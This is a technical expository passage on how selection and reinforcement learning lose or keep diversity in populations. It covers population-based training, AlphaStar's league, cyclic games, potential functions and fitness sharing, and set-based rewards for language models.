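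Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, call this failure hyperparameter collapse. They distinguish it from diversity collapse, in which repeated copying leaves the whole population close to one solution. They trained 32 agents at a time to control simulated bodies, and compared population-based training (PBT) with a random search in which the agents never copy one another. The table shows the best agent's reward after 50 million and 1 billion training steps, with their method, MF-PBT, in the last column of each group.

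| Body | Random, 50M | PBT, 50M | MF-PBT, 50M | Random, 1B | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

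Ordinary PBT kept up with random search early on but fell behind on four of the five bodies by the end. On Walker2D it barely improved after the first 50 million steps. The humanoid has local optima, such as running on one leg, and an agent has to go through a period of much lower rewards to escape them.

To isolate diversity collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed settings and let the agents copy only weights. PBT still did worse than independent agents on some of the bodies. They attribute this to lost diversity, which they infer from the rewards rather than from a measure of how much the agents differed. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT did better than independent agents when the settings were fixed, so its failure there when the settings varied probably came from the way it changed them.

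MF-PBT divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which compare scores every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Within each group, copies of the best two agents replace the worst two. Agents from other groups can replace the next two from the bottom if they score higher. An agent that copies from a slower group takes both weights and settings, but one that copies from a faster group takes only the weights. This stops an early cut in the learning rate from spreading to the slower groups.

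The method had the highest reward on every body at both times. But it protects variety only by slowing the competition and partly dividing it, much as islands do in program search. The score is still fixed, so an agent gains nothing by being different.

A designer can add such a gain. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) trains networks with conflicting goals, such as accuracy and fairness. It first ranks the networks that no other network beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. Among these, the next place always goes to the network whose scores are furthest from those already ranked. If three networks score $(0.90, 0.60)$, $(0.89, 0.61)$ and $(0.70, 0.85)$, the third ranks above the second because the second nearly duplicates the first. A network therefore ranks lower when others have similar scores, which makes the payoff frequency-dependent.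 However, the distance depends only on scores, so two networks that reach the same accuracy and fairness in different ways count as duplicates.

### Populations of language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies population-based training to language models that learn from checkable answers. Eight models train separately, and each is scored by its accuracy on a set of validation problems. Because copying weights too often reduces diversity, a model in the bottom quarter copies another only if it is far behind the best. If the gap is smaller, the program changes only that model's settings. A model that copies can also take its weights from one of up to ten high-scoring earlier versions, so a good solution can return after every current model has moved away from it.

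Average test accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 75.4% with eight independent models to 77.6%. On a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and other problems it rose from 49.3% to 60.6%. The gain was largest when the researchers deliberately started the puzzle training with poor settings. Independent models then averaged 40.9% and the full method 76.4%. Most of that gain came from copying, since models that could copy but not change their settings averaged 70.1%.

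Xu and colleagues also compared populations of 8 and 16 models on the puzzles:

| Number of models | Best validation accuracy | Best test accuracy | Different settings tried | Copying events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.35% | 79.36% | 205 | 82 |
| 16 | 82.10% | 80.96% | 363 | 180 |

Each population size was run once, and the larger population used twice as much computing power. The best of 16 models will also tend to beat the best of 8 by luck alone. Each model copied another about ten times in the smaller population and eleven times in the larger one, so the extra models did not make copying rarer.

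The models in a population end up performing very similarly. In a test with larger models, the standard deviation of their average accuracies was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for independent models. This consistency is desirable for reliable training, but it doesn't show whether the models give similar answers. There is some evidence that each model's own output became less varied, since accuracy in the 16-model run tended to rise as the entropy of the models' word choices fell. Some variety in settings remained, with two training objectives in use throughout the main puzzle run. Neither objective can disappear for good, because perturbation can switch a model to either one at any time.

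### Scoring agents by their win rate

When the members of a population play against one another, a strategy's score becomes its average chance of winning against the current mix of strategies. This is the same frequency-dependent payoff as in preference training.

Suppose a strategy game has three ways to play. Defending beats an early rush, expanding the economy beats defending, and rushing beats expanding, each 80% of the time. In a population of 16 rushers, 2 defenders and 2 expanders, the average win rates are 50% for rushing, 71% for defending and 29% for expanding. Defenders will therefore spread, as they should when rushing is common.

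Population-based training's copying rule would break this cycle in one round. The bottom 20% of the population consists of both expanders and two rushers, so all four copy stronger agents and expanding disappears. Defending then takes over the whole population in about five rounds. An expander would now win 80% of its games, but there is none left to copy. Under the replicator equation, expanding would have become rare without dying out, and would have recovered once defenders were common.

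A payoff based on win rates can reward a strategy for beating whatever is common, but it can't bring back a strategy that no agent plays. Perturbing a learning rate is unlikely to recreate it either, so an agent would have to discover it again through training.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, dealt with this problem in 2019 by giving agents different jobs and keeping old versions as opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of strategies and counter-strategies that keep adapting to one another. Every so often, an agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, which never learns again. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) sets out who trains against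 whom:

| Type of agent | Opponents in training | After adding a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | themselves and all frozen copies | keep training |
| Main exploiters | the main agents | may restart |
| League exploiters | all frozen copies | may restart |

A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents, so it can succeed with a trick that would fail against any other opponent. The main agents then have to learn to counter it. When an exploiter restarts, it is reset to the agent trained by imitating human games, and can look for a different weakness from there.

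Agents in the league also played more games against opponents they found hard to beat. Suppose an agent beats 99 frozen opponents 95% of the time but beats one other only 5% of the time. The difficult opponent would appear in 1% of games if the program chose opponents evenly, but in 16% if it chose them in proportion to the agent's chance of losing. With the second method, a counter-strategy affects training because it wins, even if the league contains only one copy of it.

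AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races. According to DeepMind (2019), league training was fully automated and started only from agents trained by supervised learning. The ranking is strong evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't show how much the exploiters, the frozen copies or the human games each contributed. The exploiters evidently missed some weaknesses, since a later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

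Much of the league's variety came from its designers, who decided in advance that it would always contain agents of each type. Exploiters didn't compete with main agents for places, so a strong main agent could not push them out the way defenders pushed out expanders.

### What the frozen copies preserve

Frozen copies preserve old strategies as opponents, even if no current agent still plays them. If the league in the example had frozen an expander before the first round, a current agent that could only defend would keep losing 80% of its games against that copy. This gives the agent a reason to learn a counter to expanding and to remember it. A single network can store several such counters if it can see enough of its opponent's play to choose between them.

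Playing against frozen agents does not by itself make payoffs frequency-dependent. Suppose the league has frozen five rushers, three defenders and two expanders, and current agents play only against these ten. Rushing wins 47% of games, defending 59% and expanding 44%, no matter how many current agents use each strategy. Because these rewards are fixed, the collapse argument applies and defending takes over.

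The payoffs change only when the league adds new copies. After it has frozen six more defenders, expanding wins 57.5% of games against the whole list and defending wins 55.6%, so expanding becomes the best reply. Rewards depend on frequency again, but on frequencies across the league's accumulated history, which lag behind those in the current population.

In what game theorists call fictitious play, each new strategy is the best reply to everything played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the latest strategy may keep switching, as in the two-action entropy example. The variety in a league built this way may therefore be mostly in its archive of past agents. Someone who uses only the newest agent could get a single strategy, unless that agent has learned to vary its play.

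### Cycles in real games

Frozen copies of earlier versions are useful only if strategies can beat one another in a cycle. In a game without cycles, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats every earlier version, so training against the latest version is enough.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that real games combine both patterns. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. Most cycles occur at middling levels of skill, and the strongest strategies form few. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this shape and test the idea on nine two-player games.

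Nash clustering measures the width. A program finds a Nash equilibrium among all the strategies, sets aside the strategies in that equilibrium as one layer, and repeats this with the rest. A layer with one strategy has no cycle, while a layer with many contains strategies that counter one another.

This shape explains why a population helps an agent improve. Suppose three medium-strength strategies beat one another in a cycle. An agent that trains only against its latest version can move from one to the next forever, winning each time without getting any stronger. If all three are among its opponents, it can beat them all only by finding a strategy outside the cycle. The population therefore needs to be about as large as the widest layer the agent must pass through.

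Records of human games support this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in games from two online chess sites. The layers were never much larger than 50 strategies, and simulated training on the data converged when the starting population had at least 50 members. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the largest layers among mid-rated players.

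A win-rate payoff can preserve only limited diversity because there are few distinct strategies at the highest skill level. An agent may need to play against many strategies as it improves, but if one top strategy beats all the others, selection on win rates will leave only that strategy. Preference training likewise ends with a single answer when a majority prefers that answer to every alternative.

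### Self-play with language models

The models in Xu and colleagues' experiments never played against one another, and no model's accuracy depended on what the others did, so their gains provide no evidence about whether a league of language models would settle. Xu and colleagues describe PopuLoRA, which Castanyer and colleagues introduced in 2026, as the method closest to their own. PopuLoRA does involve interaction, because it trains a population of teachers and a population of students together on reasoning problems. As in AlphaStar's league, the separate roles guarantee that both types continue to exist, but not that the teachers differ from one another.

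The convergence proofs for preference training cover the simpler case where only one model is being trained. They don't cover the exploiters with separate objectives and the growing list of opponents that a league adds. Convergence also wouldn't guarantee diversity, because a league can converge on one strategy that beats all the others.

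## Whether each case maximises some hidden quantity

In the first two-outcome example, selection carried A's share past the point where the average payoff was highest. Some other quantity, computed from the whole distribution, may still rise throughout. If one does, the population cannot cycle, and if that quantity has a single peak, selection will end at that peak.

### Payoffs as slopes

A potential function is a number $F(p)$ whose slopes are the payoffs. The economist Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, requires only that the differences match:

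$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_j} = f_i - f_j$$

If a small share $\epsilon$ of the population switches from outcome $j$ to outcome $i$, $F$ changes by about $\epsilon(f_i - f_j)$, so a switch to an outcome with a higher payoff raises $F$. A term common to all payoffs cancels out of this difference, and also out of the replicator equation, where it changes every payoff and the average by the same amount.

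Under the replicator equation, $F$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = \sum_i p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The second step works because the terms $p_i(f_i - \bar f)$ add up to zero. The result is the variance of payoffs across the population, so $F$ rises as long as any two outcomes in the population earn different payoffs.

With only two outcomes, a potential always exists. Adding up A's advantage over B as A's share grows from zero gives

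$$F(p) = \int_0^p \big(f_A(q) - f_B(q)\big)\,dq$$

In the first section's example, A earned $3 - 4p$ and B earned 1, so selection was maximising $F = 2p - 2p^2$. This is zero at both vertices and peaks at the even split, where selection stops. When A's share is 10%, the payoffs are 2.6 and 1, and $F$ rises at a rate of $0.09 \times 1.6^2 = 0.23$.

Whether a system with a potential keeps its diversity depends on the potential's shape. If A earns $4p - 1$ against B's 1, then $F = 2p^2 - 2p$, which is lowest at the even split, so selection moves the population towards all A or all B. If A earns $6 - 4p$, still against B's 1, then $F = 5p - 2p^2$, which rises all the way to $p = 1$. For the two guppy patterns, the field results imply that $F$ slopes upwards when a pattern makes up 25% of the males and downwards when it makes up 75%, so it has a peak in between.

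*Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (Sandholm, 1997) proves that $F$ also rises under any other smooth learning rule in which changes in share correlate positively with payoffs. Softmax policy gradient meets this condition if it treats the current payoffs as constants, and $F$ then rises at the rate $\sum_i (p_i a_i)^2$.

According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), the replicator equation even takes the steepest route up $F$ if distance is measured in a way that gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. The squared length of a small step is $\sum_i (dp_i)^2/p_i$, so a tiny change in an outcome with a 1% share is about seven times as long as the same change in an outcome with a 50% share.

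### Payoffs that depend only on an outcome's own share

For a fixed reward, the potential is the average reward, $F = \sum_i r_i p_i$. It is linear in $p$, so it has no unique maximum when several outcomes tie for the highest reward.

Several of the rewards in earlier sections have the form $f_i = u_i(p_i)$, in which an outcome's payoff depends on its own share and on no other. Sandholm gives a formula that covers all of them:

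$$F(p) = \sum_i \int^{p_i} u_i(a)\,da$$

If each $u_i$ falls as outcome $i$'s share rises, $F$ is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between any two distributions is higher than the average of its values at those two. $F$ therefore has exactly one peak on the simplex, and under the replicator equation a population that starts with every outcome present converges to it. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) similarly shows that games in which an action's reward falls as more players choose it often have several equilibria when there are few players, but almost always just one when there are many.

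The single peak can still lie on a face. The crowding penalty $r_i - c\,p_i$ has the potential

$$F(p) = \sum_i r_i p_i - \frac{c}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is strictly concave for every positive $c$. In the running example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the peak nevertheless excludes the third outcome unless $c$ exceeds 1. An outcome is safe from exclusion if its payoff grows without limit as its share approaches zero.

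### Dividing a reward by the outcome's share

The payoff $r_i/p_i$ has this property. Its potential is

$$F(p) = \sum_i r_i \log p_i$$

which falls towards minus infinity as the share of any rewarded outcome approaches zero. It peaks where the shares are proportional to the rewards. This potential applies to fitness sharing between separate niches, to inverse probability scaling and, with both rewards equal to 1, to an idealised sex ratio.

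The average payoff is $\sum_i p_i \times r_i/p_i = \sum_i r_i$, whatever the distribution. With two peaks of heights 10 and 5, it stays at 15 as the population moves from an even split to the equilibrium of two to one, while $F$ rises from −10.4 to −9.5.

Sinha and colleagues state the objective of inverse probability scaling as the average of $r_i/p_i$, which is a constant, so its full gradient is zero. Training works because the program treats the probability in the denominator as fixed. The update to each logit is then $r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$, which is the gradient of $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$, so training maximises this sum instead of the stated objective.

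Sandholm proves that if a game has a potential, and doubling the number of individuals with every outcome multiplies every payoff by $2^k$, then for any $k$ other than −1 the total payoff is $k + 1$ times a potential for the game. Selection therefore raises the total when $k$ is above −1, as with fixed rewards, where $k = 0$. When $k$ is below −1, the factor is negative and selection lowers the total. For example, two outcomes with payoffs of $1/p_i^2$ have an average payoff of 11.1 at a split of 90 to 10 and only 4 at the even split, where selection takes them. The payoff $r_i/p_i$ has $k = -1$, which is the boundary between raising and lowering the total.

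Estimating the share from a small group weakens the protection for rare outcomes. Before GRPO's normalisation, an answer with probability $p_i$ earns on average

$$u_i(p_i) = r_i\,\frac{1 - (1-p_i)^G}{p_i}$$

per copy in groups of $G$ samples. This still falls as the answer becomes more common, so the potential is still strictly concave, but the payoff can never exceed $G\,r_i$. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.05 and the group size is 16. Once the first has almost all the probability, it earns 1 and the second earns at most 0.8, so the second disappears. Exact scaling would have kept it at about 5%. The limit matters little when every correct answer earns the same reward.

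### What selection on the sex ratio maximises

Because children do not inherit their parents' sex, the replicator equation applies to kinds of parent. Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, gives each kind a fixed share $s$ of sons and derives the change in the population's share of males $m$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{1-m}\right)\text{Var}(s)$$

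The term in brackets is the advantage of a son over a daughter. The variance measures how much parents differ in the share of sons they produce. If all parents produce the same share, the sex ratio cannot change.

The potential is $\log m + \log(1-m)$, the logarithm of the product of the two sexes' shares. Shaw and Mohler showed in 1953 that selection increases this product. Sigmund adds that the population takes the steepest path up, as measured by the same weighted distance as before.

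This potential is strictly concave when written in terms of the two sexes, but has flat directions when written in terms of kinds of parent, meaning that the mixture of parents can change without changing the potential. Selection therefore fixes the sex ratio but not the mixture of families that produces it.

Sigmund also considers an imaginary species with $N$ sexes, each able to mate with every sex but its own. Selection raises the chance that two randomly chosen individuals can mate. With three sexes at 50%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 62%, and it peaks at 67% when the sexes are equally common. Sigmund found this somewhat disappointing, because a model in which all but two sexes died out would have helped to explain why real species have two.

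### When the average payoff is also the potential

An entropy bonus gives outcome $i$ the payoff $r_i - \beta \log p_i$. Leaving out a constant, the potential is

$$F(p) = \sum_i r_i p_i + \beta H(p)$$

which is also the average payoff. With a KL penalty, the potential is likewise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Selection here does maximise the average payoff, although the payoffs depend on frequency.

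Adding a small share to outcome $i$ changes the average payoff in two ways. The added share receives $f_i$, and the total payoff to the existing share changes by $p_i\,u_i'(p_i)$ per unit added. Selection responds only to the first effect. With an entropy bonus, the second effect is $-\beta$ for every outcome, so it cancels when outcomes are compared. With three or more outcomes, fixed rewards and logarithmic terms like this one are the only payoffs of the form $u_i(p_i)$ for which it always cancels.

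For visit-based rewards, the derivation runs in reverse. The method that Zahavy and colleagues describe starts with a concave function of the visit frequencies and uses its slopes as the rewards, so a potential exists by design. In *Learning in Mean Field Games*, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015) apply fictitious play to a very large population moving through continuous space, where everyone replies to the average of past rounds. They prove that play approaches equilibrium when the costs are slopes of a potential, and give a symmetry test for whether the costs meet this condition.

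### When selection stops away from the best average

A crowding penalty affects others unequally, because it falls on more individuals where an outcome is common. Suppose two outcomes have rewards of 2 and 1, and each payoff is $r_i - 2p_i$. If $p$ is the share of the first outcome, the payoffs are

$$f_1 = 2 - 2p, \qquad f_2 = 2p - 1$$

They are equal at $p = 0.75$, where both are 0.5 and selection stops. The potential and the average payoff are

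$$F = 3p - 2p^2, \qquad \bar f = 5p - 4p^2 - 1$$

$F$ peaks at 0.75, as it must. The average payoff peaks at 0.625, where it is 0.5625.

At $p = 0.625$, the first outcome earns 0.75 and the second 0.25, so selection still favours the first. If another 1% of the population switches to it, the switchers' gain adds 0.005 to the average. The extra crowding lowers the reward for everyone already at the first outcome by 0.02 and raises it for everyone left at the second by 0.02. Together, these changes lower the average by about 0.005, which cancels the switchers' gain. Beyond this point, the loss exceeds the gain, but the switchers bear almost none of that loss.

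*Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* describes a correction that adjusts each outcome's payoff for its effect on the payoffs of others. In this example the correction subtracts a further $2p_i$, so the payoffs become $r_i - 4p_i$. These are equal at $p = 0.625$, where the original average is highest, so selection now stops there. In some settings, the loss without such a correction is limited. For drivers choosing routes whose delays rise linearly with traffic, total delay at equilibrium is at most a third above the lowest possible.

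### The cycle test for a payoff matrix

With three or more outcomes, a potential may not exist. When individuals meet in pairs, a payoff matrix lists the payoff $A_{ij}$ to outcome $i$ against outcome $j$, and $f_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$. A condition that Hofbauer and Sigmund give for general payoffs then becomes a simple test. A potential exists exactly when every three outcomes satisfy

$$A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki} = A_{ik} + A_{kj} + A_{ji}$$

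The two sides go round the same three outcomes in opposite directions. For rock, paper and scissors in that order, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth $-L$, the left side is $-3L$ and the right side is 3, so the game fails the condition for every positive $L$.

No potential $F$ can exist. If one did, moving the population along the edge of the triangle from all rock to all paper would raise $F$ by $(1+L)/2$, which is paper's advantage over rock added up along the way. Moving along the other two edges, to all scissors and then back to all rock, would raise it by the same amount each time. The population would be back where it started with $F$ higher by $3(1+L)/2$, but a function of the distribution can have only one value there.

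A case that fails the test can still keep its diversity, since the shares spiral in to the even mix when $L$ is below 1. The product of the three shares rises along the way, but this is specific to the replicator equation, whereas a potential rises under a wide range of learning rules.

*Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* identifies a condition that explains this stability. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$, it requires

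$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\big(f_i(q) - f_i(p)\big) \le 0$$

When the shares move from $p$ to $q$, the outcomes that gain share must on balance lose payoff relative to those that lose share. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition strictly when $L$ is below 1 and with equality when $L$ is 1. The work lists a different quantity for proving convergence under each of five learning rules in games of this kind, so each rule needs its own argument.

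A crowding penalty can stabilise the cycle without creating a potential, because it changes only the entries $A_{ii}$, which do not appear in the test for one. The same is true of the penalty that Munos and colleagues add to preference training, since it depends only on an answer's own probability. A population like the lizards that Friedman and colleagues studied could therefore settle at a stable mixture without maximising any potential.

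A symmetric matrix, in which both members of every pair receive the same payoff, always has a potential, equal to half the average payoff. This covers pairs of alleles with fixed fitness, because both alleles in an animal receive that animal's fitness. In the earlier example of heterozygote advantage, average fitness is $1 - 0.1p^2 - 0.3(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p = 0.75$, the frequency at which the alleles coexist. Selection there maximises average fitness, and diversity survives because the average fitness curve peaks at a mix of both alleles.

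Comparisons between answers leave less room for a useful potential. If one answer wins with probability $P$, the other wins with probability $1 - P$, so the two sides of the test always add up to 3 and must both equal 1.5. When every three answers satisfy this, each probability has the form

$$P(i \succ j) = \tfrac12 + u_i - u_j$$

where $u_i$ is a fixed score for answer $i$. The payoffs then differ only by these scores, and the potential is as linear as that of a fixed reward. Preference training against the model's own answers therefore has either a linear potential or none. In the example where 60% of people prefer A to B, $F = 0.1p$, which is why B disappeared. The same applies to game-playing agents that earn their win rate against the current population.

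Three answers can also fail the test without forming a circle. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 73% prefer 2 to 3, and 88% prefer 1 to 3. The two sides of the test are 1.58 and 1.42, so no potential exists. Answer 1 still beats both of the others and takes over.

### Three peaks that share fitness

Fitness sharing with overlapping niches gives peak $i$ the payoff

$$f_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j s_{ij}\,p_j}$$

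where $s_{ij}$ is the overlap between two peaks and $s_{ii} = 1$. These payoffs are not straight-line functions of the shares, so the test uses the slope of $f_i$ with respect to $p_j$ in place of $A_{ij}$ and must hold at every distribution.

Suppose three peaks of height 1 stand in a row. Neighbours overlap by 0.25, and the two outer peaks do not overlap. When the peaks hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, the two sides of the test are −1.86 and −4.41. Sharing fails the test because, although the overlap is symmetric, an extra individual on the middle peak lowers the payoff on the uncrowded third peak much more than an extra individual on the third peak lowers the payoff on the middle one.

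Sharing passes the test if every pair of peaks overlaps equally, because each payoff then depends only on the peak's own share. If the overlaps are unequal, sharing generally fails it. The three peaks in the example still have an equilibrium at 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, and small departures from it die away. Sharing therefore works here without a potential, but the general argument that the population must settle no longer applies.

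Subtracting the overlap instead of dividing by it would restore the potential. The payoff $r_i - c\sum_j s_{ij}\,p_j$ combines a fixed reward with a symmetric matrix, so it has a potential, which is the average reward minus $c/2$ times the average overlap between two random individuals. The penalty on average similarity in protein design has this form, and it can miss a collapse onto opposite groups because its potential has flat directions.

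### The cases compared

The table lists diversity as guaranteed if every outcome with a positive reward keeps a positive share in a very large population that changes smoothly. Chance can still remove outcomes from a small population. A dash means there is no potential whose shape could matter.

| Case | Payoff | Potential function | Strictly concave? | Diversity guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
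| Fixed reward, including the usual score in population-based training | $r_i$ | $\sum_i r_i p_i$ | No, linear | No |
| Idealised sex ratio | $1/m$ for sons, $1/(1-m)$ for daughters | $\log m + \log(1-m)$ | Yes, in the shares of the sexes | Yes for the two sexes, no for kinds of parent |
| Two colour forms | Depends on the species | Always exists | Depends on the payoffs | Only if each form does better when rare |
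| Fitness sharing with separate niches, exact inverse probability scaling | $r_i/p_i$ | $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$ | Yes | Yes |
| Fitness sharing with three or more overlapping niches | $r_i/\sum_j s_{ij}p_j$ | Generally none | – | No, depends on overlaps and heights |
| Crowding penalty | $r_i - c\,p_i$ | $\sum_i r_i p_i - \frac{c}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$ | Yes | Only if $c$ is large enough |
| Entropy bonus | $r_i - \beta\log p_i$ | $\sum_i r_i p_i + \beta H(p)$ | Yes | Yes, but shares can be tiny |
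| Entropy of visits | $-\log d(s,a)$ | Entropy of the visit frequencies | Yes | Yes for reachable states, averaged over policies |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Win 1, loss $-L$ | None | – | Only if $L$ is below 1 |
| Preferences between answers, win rates between agents | $\sum_j p_j P(i \succ j)$ | None, or linear | No | No |

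## Whether a reward on whole populations answers the collapse argument

Fitness sharing, entropy bonuses and rewards for rare visits all make selection climb a potential function that peaks at a mixture of outcomes. These rewards could count as escaping the collapse argument, because it depends on a linear objective and theirs is curved. But selection still maximises a single number, so the designer may only have switched from scoring single outcomes to scoring whole distributions.

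### The case that the change is real

Under a linear objective, a mixture never scores higher than its best part, but under entropy, an even split between A and B scores higher than always giving either one. The lemma by Zahavy and colleagues implies that a designer can't always get the optima of a nonlinear objective like entropy by choosing fixed rewards.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) uses this difference to define set reinforcement learning. A function scores several independent draws from a policy together, and no reward for single draws gives the same average as that function for every policy. Averaging the draws' ordinary rewards doesn't qualify, because it gives the ordinary objective again.

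For example, a pair of draws could score 1 if it contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Policies that always give A or always give B then score 0. A fixed reward for each outcome could match these scores only by giving 0 to both A and B, so every mixture would also average 0, but an even mixture averages one half under the pair reward.

### The case that the scalar has only moved

A potential function gives each distribution a fixed score, just as a fixed reward gives each outcome a fixed score, and one particular mixture scores highest. In the running example, fitness sharing moves a population from a 30%, 30%, 40% split to a 40%, 40%, 20% split, although the first was at least as varied.

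A crowding penalty within each population can even reduce the differences between populations. Suppose A and B have equal fixed rewards, and one population has 60% A while another has 20%. The replicator equation leaves both shares unchanged, but adding a crowding penalty moves both to 50%. A company that trained ten models this way could end up with the same mixture in all ten.

Optimising a reward on whole populations still maximises a single number, but this is a weak objection because the same is true of almost any coherent goal, including keeping a population varied. Anyone who can rank distributions consistently, without sudden jumps, can express the ranking as a single number. Fixed rewards destroy diversity because their average is linear in the population's proportions, whereas a reward on whole populations can be nonlinear. The objection does show that the final mixture is not neutral,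 because its proportions follow from the designer's choices.

### Expected utility and the preference for mixtures

Expected utility theory also supports a linear objective. In this theory, a rational agent gives each outcome a utility and maximises the average, which is $J(p)$ with utilities in place of rewards. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent must behave this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

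The axiom that matters here is independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must still prefer X after mixing both options with the same third option in the same proportion. If it is indifferent between X and Y, it must remain indifferent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and mixes each of them half and half with B:

$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\sim\; \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 B = B$$

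The symbol $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent, so it can't prefer a coin toss between A and B to getting B. An entropy bonus makes the agent prefer the coin toss, which breaks the axiom.

The economist Peter Diamond questioned the axiom in 1967 with an example about fairness. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson describe a version in which someone must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. They deserve it equally and would benefit equally, yet many people would rather toss a coin than choose one of them outright.

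Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by suggesting that a half chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt p$, the coin toss is worth $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$, while giving the good to one person outright is worth 1. The total has the same form as the potential for a payoff that depends only on an outcome's own share. The payoff falls as the share grows, just as each extra bit of chance adds less value.

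Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a parent who has one treat for two children and prefers to toss a coin for it. If a toss is better than giving the treat to one child, the parent seems to have a reason to toss again after the coin lands, and so on forever. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the parent tosses again only when the first child wins, that child's overall chance falls to one quarter and the other's rises to three quarters.

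This puzzle doesn't arise for a trained policy that outputs whichever answer it draws. Diamond's example shows that preferring a mixture can be reasonable, but it covers only cases where the chances themselves matter to someone. A fair chance of selection doesn't benefit a drug molecule. Chemists want variety because they will test several molecules, so the value lies in the set they end up with.

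### When one best set is enough

Defenders of independence usually reply that Diamond's example describes the outcomes too narrowly. "Bobbie gets the good after a fair toss" and "Bobbie gets the good because someone picked him" could be different outcomes with different utilities. The preference for a coin toss then satisfies the axiom, at least formally. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or give up the axiom.

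The collapse argument also applies to populations if a whole set of answers counts as one outcome, because the average score is then linear in the probabilities of the different sets. A policy can therefore reach the maximum average score by producing one best set every time.

This can be enough for a user who sees the whole set. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a language model to write $K$ different answers in a single output and rewards it for how many are valid. If $K$ is at least the number of valid answers, the best policy lists all the valid answers, and it can do so deterministically.

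A fixed reward for sets doesn't prevent collapse if there are more valid answers than places in the set. With ten valid answers and three places, 120 different sets earn the maximum reward, so a model can list the same three answers every time without losing any reward, and the other seven may never appear.

### Why independent draws force a spread

Most of the language-model methods in this field draw each answer separately, so the policy can't choose a set directly. If it gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, two independent draws produce these sets:

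| Set | Probability | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.9$ | At $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two A's | $p^2$ | 25% | 81% | 100% |
| one of each | $2p(1-p)$ | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| two B's | $(1-p)^2$ | 25% | 1% | 0% |

If only the mixed set has value, the best policy is the even split. The average score is linear in the three probabilities in the table, so it can't have an isolated peak inside the triangle of all possible combinations. But independent draws can reach only the combinations on a curve, which excludes always producing one of each, and a linear function can have its highest value in the middle of a curve.

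The two descriptions of frequency-dependent rewards are consistent because a reward for sets of outputs is linear in the probabilities of the sets but curved in the policy's own probabilities. Assigning the scalar reward to sets instead of single outputs makes a spread of outputs optimal because the outputs in each set are drawn independently.

Independent draws from an even policy still cover fewer answers than a coordinated list can. If there are ten equally good answers, ten draws give about 6.5 different ones on average, while a coordinated list of ten can include them all.

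The same problem arises in teams. According to *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023), team members who may follow different strategies never need to choose at random. But designers often want identical strategies, for example when a company puts the same control program in all its self-driving cars. The members may then be able to act differently only by choosing at random.

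Agents that share the same strategy don't always gain by randomising, however. In an example from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), ten robots earn a reward if they all take one particular action. They could earn more by coordinating on different actions, but if the extra reward is small, independent random choices would fail too often to be worthwhile.

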